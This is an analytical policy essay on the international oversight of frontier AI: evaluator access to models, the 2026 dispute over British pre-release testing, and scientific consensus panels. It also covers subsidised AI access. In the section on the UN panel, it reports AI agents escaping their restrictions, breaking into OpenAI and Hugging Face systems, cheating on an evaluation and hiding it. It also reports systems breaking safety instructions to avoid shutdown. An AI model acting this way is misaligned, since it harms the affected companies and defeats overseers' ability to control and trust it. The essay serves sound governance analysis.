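AISI relies on voluntary agreements. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a record of a minister's written answer. The companies also benefit when the institutes find weaknesses in their safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown AISI and its American counterpart details of their safeguards for this purpose. A voluntary agreement takes less time than a treaty or a law, and it can cover experiments that legislators would not think to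 require.

A company that grants access voluntarily can also refuse it, or set its timing and scope to suit itself. The evaluation group METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies do give it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, though METR still needs the companies' goodwill to test a model before release.

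Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for a longer period, with access to its staff and internal systems. Anthropic set a small precedent by giving a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research the same access as an employee, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

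OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study selected models, including unreleased ones, to see whether they could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

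Depending on the project, the four assessors can see early versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. This is far more access than most outside testers have had. But OpenAI decides what each assessor needs, and the arrangement is still in its first phase. An international body that wanted its own staff inside the company would have to agree with it in advance on what they could publish and whether they could pursue a problem outside their original assignment.

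The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a right to such access. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model to check that its provider complies with the Act, or to investigate serious risks at European level. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a company that refuses access.

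Companies can sign a separate Code of Practice to help demonstrate compliance. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues found that it did not define "appropriate" precisely. On their reading, the minimum includes access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and, for most evaluations, at least 20 working days.

The Commission's power is meant for enforcing the Act and investigating risks, a narrower purpose than scientific research. An international body would not automatically share this power, though the Commission could appoint some of the body's researchers as experts. It is also unclear how much the power would help with a model that a company had kept out of Europe. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that a British minister, asked in July 2025 about giving AISI statutory powers, said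 existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. AISI still had no power to compel access in November 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

A body that built its own model would control all four levels of access. It could keep every intermediate version, record each training decision and repeat the training with one change. Outside researchers can rarely do this with a frontier model. But the findings might not apply to a company's model trained on different data with different methods, and they couldn't show whether that model was safe to release. Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative for research on internal activity, although their developers may withhold the training data. Open-weight models also lagged behind the leading closed models in AISI's comparison of hacking abilities.

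### The dispute over AISI's access in 2026

AISI's voluntary agreements still seemed secure in June 2026. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. On 1 September, however, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described this as the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

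Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports Anthropic's announcement that only a group of American organisations had the model, and that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

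On 24 September, Politico reported a broader restriction, saying that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. It cited a person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official's explanation that the companies were American and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

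A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. In public, the British government said only that AISI was still working closely with Washington and the companies. In January it had refused to give a running commentary on which models AISI was testing, so outsiders had no official list they could use to work out which models were missing.

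The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision. It attributed the change to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Trump's spokespeople and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to Rozen, its Washington correspondent.

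The next day, Narayan said publicly that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release, without admitting that any access had been lost. He confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the companies in Politico's report, and his statement did not settle whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that it could again test new OpenAI models.

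Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The period without access to Mythos 5.1 began on 1 September, at least three weeks before the first report, and neither report establishes when it ended. The White House's request could explain why Anthropic withheld the model, but Anthropic didn't publicly give that reason, and the public evidence doesn't prove it.

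### Security and dependence on one country

The American government had a serious reason to want access first. A model that can break into computer networks can also find weaknesses in US government systems, and officials wanted to secure those systems before sharing the model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that Washington finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities only weeks after AI agents breached several companies. Each additional organisation with an unprotected model is another place where someone could steal or misuse it.

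Testing can cause harm even when everyone involved is trustworthy. After a series of incidents, OpenAI announced a review of how outside partners test its models. The review covers when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, how to isolate the system and protect passwords, and when to stop a test. An international body could hardly object to such rules. It would need security at least as good as the developer's, and companies would have reason to refuse access until it could prove it met that standard.

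But Britain had its own security interest. The UK government used AISI's tests of an earlier Mythos model to warn business leaders about AI-assisted attacks. Two government pilot projects used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit. If Washington keeps a model to itself while it repairs American systems, its allies have less time to repair theirs before the model or one like it becomes widely available. A short American review with a fixed deadline would address much of Washington's concern and leave allies more time for repairs.

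A research body with access agreements from both OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced the same problem, since the reported request applied to both. Agreements with several American companies protect against one of them withdrawing access, but not against a decision by the US government. Even AISI, which belongs to a close US ally and had years of experience with these models, had to rely on ministers to restore its access. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A body that included China would probably find the negotiations even harder.

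Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to put more effort into work that doesn't require early access, such as standards for companies that test AI and ways to identify and trace AI agents. An international body could do the same, and use open-weight models for research that doesn't need the latest system. To evaluate unreleased American models reliably, it would also need a commitment from the US government. Its founding agreement could allow a national security review before each model is shared, set a time limit for that review, and require a written explanation if the US refuses access. The US could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so openly.

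## Building scientific consensus

Most governments can't test frontier models themselves, and those that can still see only part of the evidence. A consensus assessment can give them a fuller picture. Without one, a minister who hears one scientist predict disaster and another dismiss the idea can't tell whether the field is evenly split or one of the two is nearly alone. An assessment's authors usually run no experiments, so they depend on what developers and outside testers choose to publish.

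### The IPCC's procedure

The IPCC, the climate panel that two UN agencies set up in 1988, has the best-known procedure for building scientific consensus. Its member governments first agree on an outline, which sets the questions the report must answer. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses the authors, who assess existing research. Ho and colleagues noted that one recent assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers.

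The authors rate their confidence in each main finding from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how far the studies agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they use phrases with fixed meanings so that readers don't attach quite different odds to the same word. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent.

Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until everyone accepts it. Delegates can change the wording, but amendments must be consistent with the underlying scientific report.

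A government will find it hard to dismiss a summary that its own delegates approved. But the approval process gives each government a chance to remove what it dislikes. When delegates approved a summary on cutting emissions in 2014, they removed several figures that grouped countries by income, although the material stayed in the full report. The process is also slow, with roughly five to seven years between full sets of reports. At that pace, an assessment of frontier AI would describe models that few people still used.

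### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relies on smaller panels with narrower questions. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the available substitutes and their cost. The scientific panel reports at least every four years, and its scientists settle their summary's text without a line-by-line negotiation. The technology panel, which includes people from the industries concerned, also answers governments' questions as they come up.

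The treaty's members meet every year and can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without ratifying a new agreement. This lets them act on the assessments they receive.

Small panels work well for questions that a few dozen specialists can answer, such as whether a particular chemical has a safe substitute. Some questions about AI are similar, for example how much current models help an unskilled person break into a computer network. How AI affects employment is a much broader question, and a panel of security specialists would have little authority on it.

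### The Commission on Frontier AI

Ho and colleagues modelled their proposed Commission on Frontier AI on these bodies and on the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. The commission would assess subjects such as the dual-use abilities of advanced systems, the distribution of AI's benefits, and the effect of regulation on innovation. They argued that experts disagreed widely and might disagree more as the effects of AI grew, which would make it harder for countries to act together. Some dangers might also need an international response before any harm had occurred.

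One main obstacle, according to the proposal, was that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023, whereas the IPCC had thousands of papers to assess. The Commission might therefore have to stimulate research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. It could also write a "conceptual framework", as the biodiversity panel did, so that people from different disciplines would use the same terms.

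The other obstacle was politics. Ho and colleagues wanted the experts clearly separated from the governments that would act on their findings. The governing bodies would have broad geographical representation, and the working groups would be mostly scientists. They accepted that broad representation might make agreement harder. If member states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, the work could be more exposed to political interests than the IPCC's, because AI had no established discipline comparable to climate science.

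They concluded that the Commission's aim was worthwhile in most circumstances but that it might fail to produce a consensus, especially if it sought broad political representation. They suggested that less formal advisory panels with less political authority might do better because AI changes fast. Governments have since tried both a less formal arrangement and a more representative one.

### The International AI Safety Report

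Governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim edition, the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out the following May, with a secretariat at the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI). The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, because a yearly report had proved too slow.

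About 100 experts contribute to each full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Some 30 governments and several international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on the drafts. Contributors to the 2026 edition came from universities, policy institutes and Apollo Research, which now tests OpenAI's models. Few people have studied frontier AI systems closely, so some of the experts who assess the evidence also produce it. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication.

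The chair has ultimate responsibility for the text, and governments do not approve it line by line. An expert who disagrees with a passage therefore can't block it. The updates carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that support the work. But readers can't learn from a general disclaimer which passages were disputed, or by how many contributors.

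### The UN panel

The more representative body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In 2024, a group of UN advisers called for a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). The General Assembly founded the panel with resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. After an open call for candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres put forward 40 names, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Guterres said the panel would let all member states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity (Euronews).

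The panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. One co-chair had to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and the posts went to Bengio, a Canadian, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The members serve in a personal capacity. A secretariat of UN staff supports them but does not direct their scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel writes an annual report and shorter thematic briefs. It also updates the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript.

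The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. According to The National, Ressa said the members included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. Members did not have to endorse every point, according to the report's disclaimer (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel will have much more time for consultation before its next annual report, due in 2027.

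| Body | What governments do | Who settles the final text | Time between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Agree on the outline, nominate authors, approve the summary | Delegates and authors together, line by line, for the summary | Five to seven years for a full set |
| Montreal Protocol's scientific panel | Request the assessment and act on it | The scientists | Up to four years |
| International AI Safety Report | Commission the report, nominate advisers | The chair | About a year, with shorter updates |
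| UN panel on AI | Appoint the members | The members, by broad consensus | A year, with thematic briefs |

### Findings and confidence

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states its conclusion about the pace of progress conditionally. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubled every four to seven months. The panel extrapolates that if this rate continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. The finding is based on one kind of task.

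The panel is blunter about control, stating without qualification that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. It cites laboratory tests in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and models' growing ability to recognise when someone is testing them. This claim is easier to establish than a forecast, since a single reliable method would refute it. The panel is more tentative about the consequences, saying that the gap between abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

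The evidence on how AI affects employment is conflicting. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. This may be right, but some of the difference could come from what the researchers measured, since the American figure covers one age group in selected occupations.

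The panel's executive summary expresses confidence in ordinary words such as "may" and "likely", with no graded scale like the IPCC's. The reader can't tell whether "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" means one chance in two or one in a thousand. Precise probabilities would be hard to defend with so little research, but in 2027 the panel could give each main finding a confidence level like the IPCC's, which requires only a judgement on the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement.

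### A test of speed

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations escaped their restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No person directed the individual steps. The panel's first thematic brief was about this incident.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The panel published its brief on 21 September, 67 days after the first report. Much of the delay was due to the time it took for evidence to appear. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, and the brief followed less than four weeks later.

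The panel could move quickly because it dealt with one event and released an "advance unedited version". It posts later versions at the same address and keeps the earlier ones available. The IPCC could hardly revise a summary this way after about 190 governments had agreed on each line.

In its brief, the panel found from the available evidence that the agents had pursued a goal nobody had assigned, cheating on an evaluation and concealing it. It also found failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and the response to the breach, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

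The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page that introduces the brief, notes only that stopping these agents does not prove people could stop more capable ones. The evidence supports this modest conclusion.

The press release goes further than this. It acknowledges that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity, but says that a graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, and that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The break-in records are direct evidence of poor security and of what the agents did. They are weaker evidence of which part of the training produced the behaviour, a question on which the panel relied on wider research. One incident at one company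 also can't establish that safeguards are failing in general.

The panel drew on disclosures by the two companies and on METR's investigation for the facts of the incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* explained that OpenAI itself had engaged METR to do a brief review that would answer a specific set of questions, without a full search for the root cause. Hugging Face, as the victim, had its own records and little reason to protect OpenAI, so the panel could compare accounts from companies with different interests, which is better than relying on one company. But if OpenAI had left out something that Hugging Face could not see and METR was not examining, the panel would probably have missed it.

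The brief and the detailed disclosures would both have been less likely if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems. The panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. An assessment body can combine reports from many companies, but only if someone provides them. Experts from frontier companies and safety institutes have no duty to engage with the panel, though Guterres encouraged them to do so after the brief appeared, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

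### When evidence arrives after the decision

Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but even a fast assessment may arrive after the chance to act has passed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term the International AI Safety Report had already used in January 2025.

The panel's own report illustrates the problem. It cites a test of AI research engineering in which agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. Models had improved since that test, so the panel warned that the results were "a floor, not a ceiling". A minister learns from this that current systems are at least as capable as the figures suggest, but not how much more capable they are.

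Waiting for better evidence is sometimes the right choice, and a simplified example can show when. Suppose a safeguard costs 10, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger it would prevent is real. In a year, researchers will know for certain. If the danger is real, an accident costing 200 might happen before then. A government that acts now pays 10. If it waits and the danger proves imaginary, it pays nothing. If it waits and the danger proves real, it pays for the safeguard a year later, and for the accident if one has happened. Let *q* be the chance of an accident during the year if the danger is real. The expected cost of waiting is then

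0.2 × (10 + 200*q*)

The average cost of waiting is 10 when *q* is 0.2. If an accident is more likely than that, the government should act at once, even though the chance that it wastes its money may be almost 80 per cent. If *q* is only 0.1, waiting costs 6 and is the better choice.

An assessment can improve such a decision long before the evidence is complete by narrowing the range for either number. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident gave neither number. The panel was probably right not to invent them with so little evidence, but it could have stated which observations would raise or lower its concern. Governments could then agree in advance how they would respond to those observations, instead of debating a response for months afterwards.

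Governments have acted on incomplete evidence before. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty initially required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990, when the science was firmer, its members agreed to phase them out. Their first decision was limited and could be revised. Some decisions about AI are similar, such as temporarily limiting agents' access to the internet, but releasing a model's weights cannot be reversed.

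### Political appointment

A body whose members depend on governments for their seats may slant its findings to please them. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility as fragile. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that bodies that fail to keep this balance lose their authority. Governments ignore scientists who don't understand political realities, but scientists under political control produce nothing of value.

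The UN panel's rules limit this danger. The General Assembly chooses the members but can't edit what they write, whereas IPCC delegates negotiate over the summary. A government that wanted to remove a finding would have to work through the members, and with 40 of them from 37 countries, one or two compliant appointees couldn't do much, though they might weaken the finding by denying it the broad consensus that Ressa described. Even when every member is honest, a strict consensus rule tends to exclude dangers that only a well-informed minority takes seriously. The panel's mandate already requires it to document disagreements, so it could address this problem by reporting such disputes with the reasons on each side.

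Politics shaped the panel's work most clearly before it had any members, when the General Assembly limited its mandate to non-military uses of AI. The panel's annual reports therefore leave out a large part of what governments worry about, and their independent authors can't correct that omission.

The pursuit of neutrality can also be political. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI systems, as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", avoids mentioning the people who develop and train them. He fears that policies built on this language will obscure who is accountable. The criticism applies less to the rest of the panel's report, where the panel says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that persuasive AI results from engineering choices.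 The definition's wording still matters, though, because legislators often copy definitions.

Broad membership also can't make up for gaps in the research. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that most evidence on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies over-represent large firms and formal work. An expert from Burkina Faso or Uganda can point out that a finding may not hold at home, but needs local studies to show it. The two international assessments also provide less of a check on each other than they seem to. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and both draw on much of the same literature, which would partly explain any agreement between them.

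### From agreement to action

Governments can accept all of the panel's findings and still do nothing. The UN set up both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual meeting that discusses the panel's reports. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House called their creation "a symbolic triumph" but expected the new mechanisms to be "mostly powerless", according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*.

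Governments talked more about AI after the summer of 2026. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches at the General Assembly in September, compared with about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. On the day the brief came out, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. According to dpa-AFX, the countries indicated in the declaration that the world needed an independent supervisory body.

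The panel probably deserves little credit for this. The declaration came out on the same day as the panel's document, so it can't have been a response unless its sponsors had seen a draft. The US Congress had already asked questions about the incident, and two other AI companies had disclosed incidents of their own. Gill attributed the growing concern to AI models that had hacked into websites. The incidents would have alarmed governments without any assessment, but the panel gave governments with no experts of their own an account that didn't come from the companies alone.

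Binding rules have not followed. In November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety but did not intend it as a negotiation over formal rules. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Guterres used the summit to ask governments to set up a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year. The American government had preferred an agreement with company executives centred on self-regulation.

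States may agree about a danger and still disagree about who should make the sacrifices needed to reduce it. A country that leads in AI gives up more by slowing down than one with no frontier developers, and science cannot settle whether it should receive something in return. A scientific assessment can at least resolve unfounded disputes about the facts, and it means states can't excuse inaction by saying that nobody knew about the danger.

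The ozone panels had more influence partly because governments had already accepted limits and met every year to reconsider them. When the scientists reported that the limits were too weak, delegates had a specific number to change. The Global Dialogue has no limits to tighten, so governments can welcome the panel's next report in May 2027 without having to decide anything.

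## Distributing access for public benefit

A government can fully accept a scientific assessment of AI and still lack the models, chips or engineers to use AI in its schools and hospitals. Researchers need access to a model to study it, while a health ministry needs affordable access for thousands of users over several years to do its work. Some proposals would have an international research body supply this second kind of access, either as aid or in exchange for something.

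### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Frontier models are very expensive to develop, so the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues proposed could buy access to them from existing developers or pay those developers to make suitable products.

One aim is to serve people whom the market neglects. A company's model may work badly in their language, fail to reflect their values, or cost more than they can afford. The company may also refuse local developers the deeper access they need, for fear that someone will copy the model. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, and work with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people need.

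The other, more speculative aim is to reward states that accept safety rules. A state might gain access by passing stricter regulation or limiting its military use of AI. Ho and colleagues also hoped that a neutral coalition with its own capable systems would make an AI race less dangerous, because a state that fell behind would have less to fear. The coalition could use the same systems to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

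These aims are hard to combine. A poor country with no AI industry gains the most from subsidised models but has few risky activities to give up in return. The United States and China, whose restraint matters most, already have frontier developers and are unlikely to change their laws to get someone else's model. Subsidised access might influence countries in between, which could one day train large models themselves. But even with these countries, the Collaborative could punish a broken promise only by withdrawing a service from hospitals and schools that had done nothing wrong. It could avoid this by supplying ordinary models unconditionally and attaching conditions only to the most capable ones.

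### Who has the computers and the models

In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Companies produced 91 per cent of these models. Computing power is similarly concentrated, with only 10 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters located outside the United States and China. The panel's figure excludes smaller and unknown clusters, although The Indian Express described it as a share of global AI computing capacity.

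The supply chain is even narrower in places. ASML in Europe makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia makes the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. The panel says a single provider has at least 80 per cent of the world market in steps like these. The three largest cloud computing companies together have more than 60 per cent of their market, as do the three largest companies selling large general-purpose models through an API.

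A body that bought for many countries could bargain better than any of them alone, but it would still face a handful of sellers, nearly all in two countries. Many of its members would also be new to the subject. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in major discussions on AI governance.

AI developers also cater for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. The panel reports an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. Funding could help speakers of those languages fairly quickly. For the other languages, someone would first have to collect enough text and speech.

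### What a research body could hand out

A research body could pay for API use, lend out computing time, help people run open-weight models, or adapt models to local languages.

| Form of access | Cost to the body | User's control | What the body can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised API use | Rises with every request | Low: the owner sets the rules and can change or withdraw the model | Close the account at once |
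| Computing time | Chips, electricity and technical support | High: users choose what to run or train | Stop the job, but not recall a model the user has already copied elsewhere |
| Open weights | No fee for many models, but someone must pay to run them | High: users can alter the model and keep data at home | Almost nothing after users have a copy |
| Models adapted to local languages | Mostly paid at the start, for data, training and tests | Depends on whether users get an API or the weights | Depends on the same choice |

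API access is the easiest of these to reverse, though closing an account can't undo what its holder has already done. The UN panel rates developers' ability to prevent misuse of their closed models as "maximum but currently insufficient", and outsiders' control over those models as "none". A hospital that depends on a closed model has to accept any changes the owner makes, and some hospitals may be unable to use one because the law forbids sending patients' records abroad. With an open-weight model, the records can stay in the building, and the developer can't revoke access.

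Adapting a model to another language usually means training it further on text or speech in that language. The panel warns that this can weaken a model's safeguards, and that models already produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local forms of abuse, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language. The body would therefore have to pay for new safety tests in each language as well as the training.

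### What $100 million buys

Companies usually charge for API use by the token. A token is a unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one, and 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words. Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model has to generate them one at a time, whereas it can process many input tokens at once.

Suppose a research body has $100 million to spend on a model that costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and its users send three tokens for every one they receive. The average price per million tokens is

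(3 × $4 + 1 × $20) / 4 = $8

The money buys 12.5 trillion tokens, which would give each of a million users about 34,000 tokens a day for a year. A quarter of these would be output, or about 6,400 words of answers, which is more than most people would want to read in a day.

Prices for the most capable models can be much higher. In April 2026 Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, to organisations that would use it for defence. It set the price after that at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The later Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 for the same amounts, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

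| Price per million input / output tokens | Average at three to one | Tokens for $100 million | Tokens for each of a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 / $20 (invented example) | $8 | 12.5 trillion | 12.5 million |
| $8 / $40 (Mythos 5.2) | $16 | 6.25 trillion | 6.25 million |
| $25 / $125 (Mythos Preview) | $50 | 2 trillion | 2 million |

The result also depends on what people do with the model. An agent working on a long task may reread its instructions and earlier work at every step. If it takes 100 steps, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 500 at each, it uses 5 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. At the prices in the invented example, this costs $21, so a user's $100 share pays for fewer than five such tasks. Discounts for repeated input could lower the cost. Speakers of some languages would get less use from the same share, because many models split text in those languages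 into more tokens than its English equivalent.

### What the tokens don't pay for

A million people with a token allowance may still be unable to do anything useful with it. A programme in a poor country would also have to find money for some or all of the following:

- electricity, devices and internet connections;
- local data, such as digitised patient records or crop prices;
- translation, adaptation and testing;
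- engineers to connect the model to the software people already use;
- training, including pay for staff while they are away from their work;
- technical support, security and protection of personal data;
- the services that have to act on the model's answers;
- studies to check whether anybody benefits.

User training alone could cost as much as the tokens. If each of the million users needed two days of training, at $50 a day for wages and teaching, it would cost another $100 million.

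The public benefits of AI also depend on the services that act on its output. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening has prevented thousands of cases of blindness, which the UN panel attributes partly to an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment. In education, about a third of teachers said they used AI in 2024, and those who didn't most often cited a lack of knowledge and skills.

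The American programme for public access to AI computing suggests that even well-equipped users need support. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Government agencies and companies contribute computing time, data, models and training. Researchers apply for these by proposing a project, and teachers can apply for resources to use in their classes. The task force that designed the full programme estimated in 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing and other resources. Running and evaluating the programme would take $60 million to $70 million a year, or about 15 per cent of the six-year total.

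NAIRR mostly serves people at American universities, who tend to have fast connections and technical staff on hand. A programme for rural clinics would almost certainly have to spend a larger share of its budget on support. This is why Ho and colleagues doubted whether the Collaborative would do more for poor countries than other kinds of development aid. For example, a clinic without reliable electricity might reasonably prefer solar panels to AI access.

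### Gavi as a model for buying

Ho and colleagues named Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, as one precedent for the Collaborative. Gavi has helped poor countries obtain vaccines since 2000, with money from donor governments and private foundations. It pools demand from dozens of countries, and the UN children's agency UNICEF negotiates with manufacturers on their behalf. A manufacturer can accept a lower price for a large, predictable order because it can plan production years ahead and doesn't have to find each customer separately.

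Pooled buying works less well when a company hasn't yet made the product or built enough factories. The company may fear that poor customers won't be able to pay, or that they will demand a very low price after it has invested. Donors can reduce this fear with an advance market commitment, a binding promise to subsidise purchases of any product that meets a published standard.

In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children. Manufacturers that joined had to supply an agreed number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. The fund paid them another $3.50 per dose until their share of it ran out. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15 per cent of the annual target of 200 million, could earn 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. That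 subsidy would cover about 64 million doses, and the company would have to supply the remaining 236 million of its ten-year commitment at the lower price. Suitable vaccines were already close to market, so the scheme is better evidence that such promises can expand supply than that they can lead to new inventions.

Countries pay part of the cost. The poorest contribute 20 cents a dose for most vaccines, and a country's contribution rises with its income until it pays the full price. The early payments raise little money, but they make governments put vaccines in their budgets and give them a reason to refuse doses they don't need.

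An AI programme could adopt pooled buying and co-payment with few changes. A ministry that had to pay even 5 per cent of its token bill would think harder about which departments should use the model. An advance market commitment would suit products that no company has made yet, such as a speech system for nurses in a language with few paying users. Donors could agree to pay a fixed sum for each consultation once the system had passed independent tests of accuracy and safety in that language.

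Copying the ten-year price would be a mistake. A vaccine can remain useful for decades, but a buyer who had fixed the price of Mythos Preview would soon have been paying three times the price of Mythos 5.2 for an older model. The contract should specify what the system must be able to do, let the supplier replace the model, and lower the price as market prices fall.

The Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed might pay for such contracts. The UN panel suggests that the fund could help coalitions of countries pool computing power, data and talent. A purchasing programme would need far less money than building a frontier model, so it could start with whatever the fund first raised.

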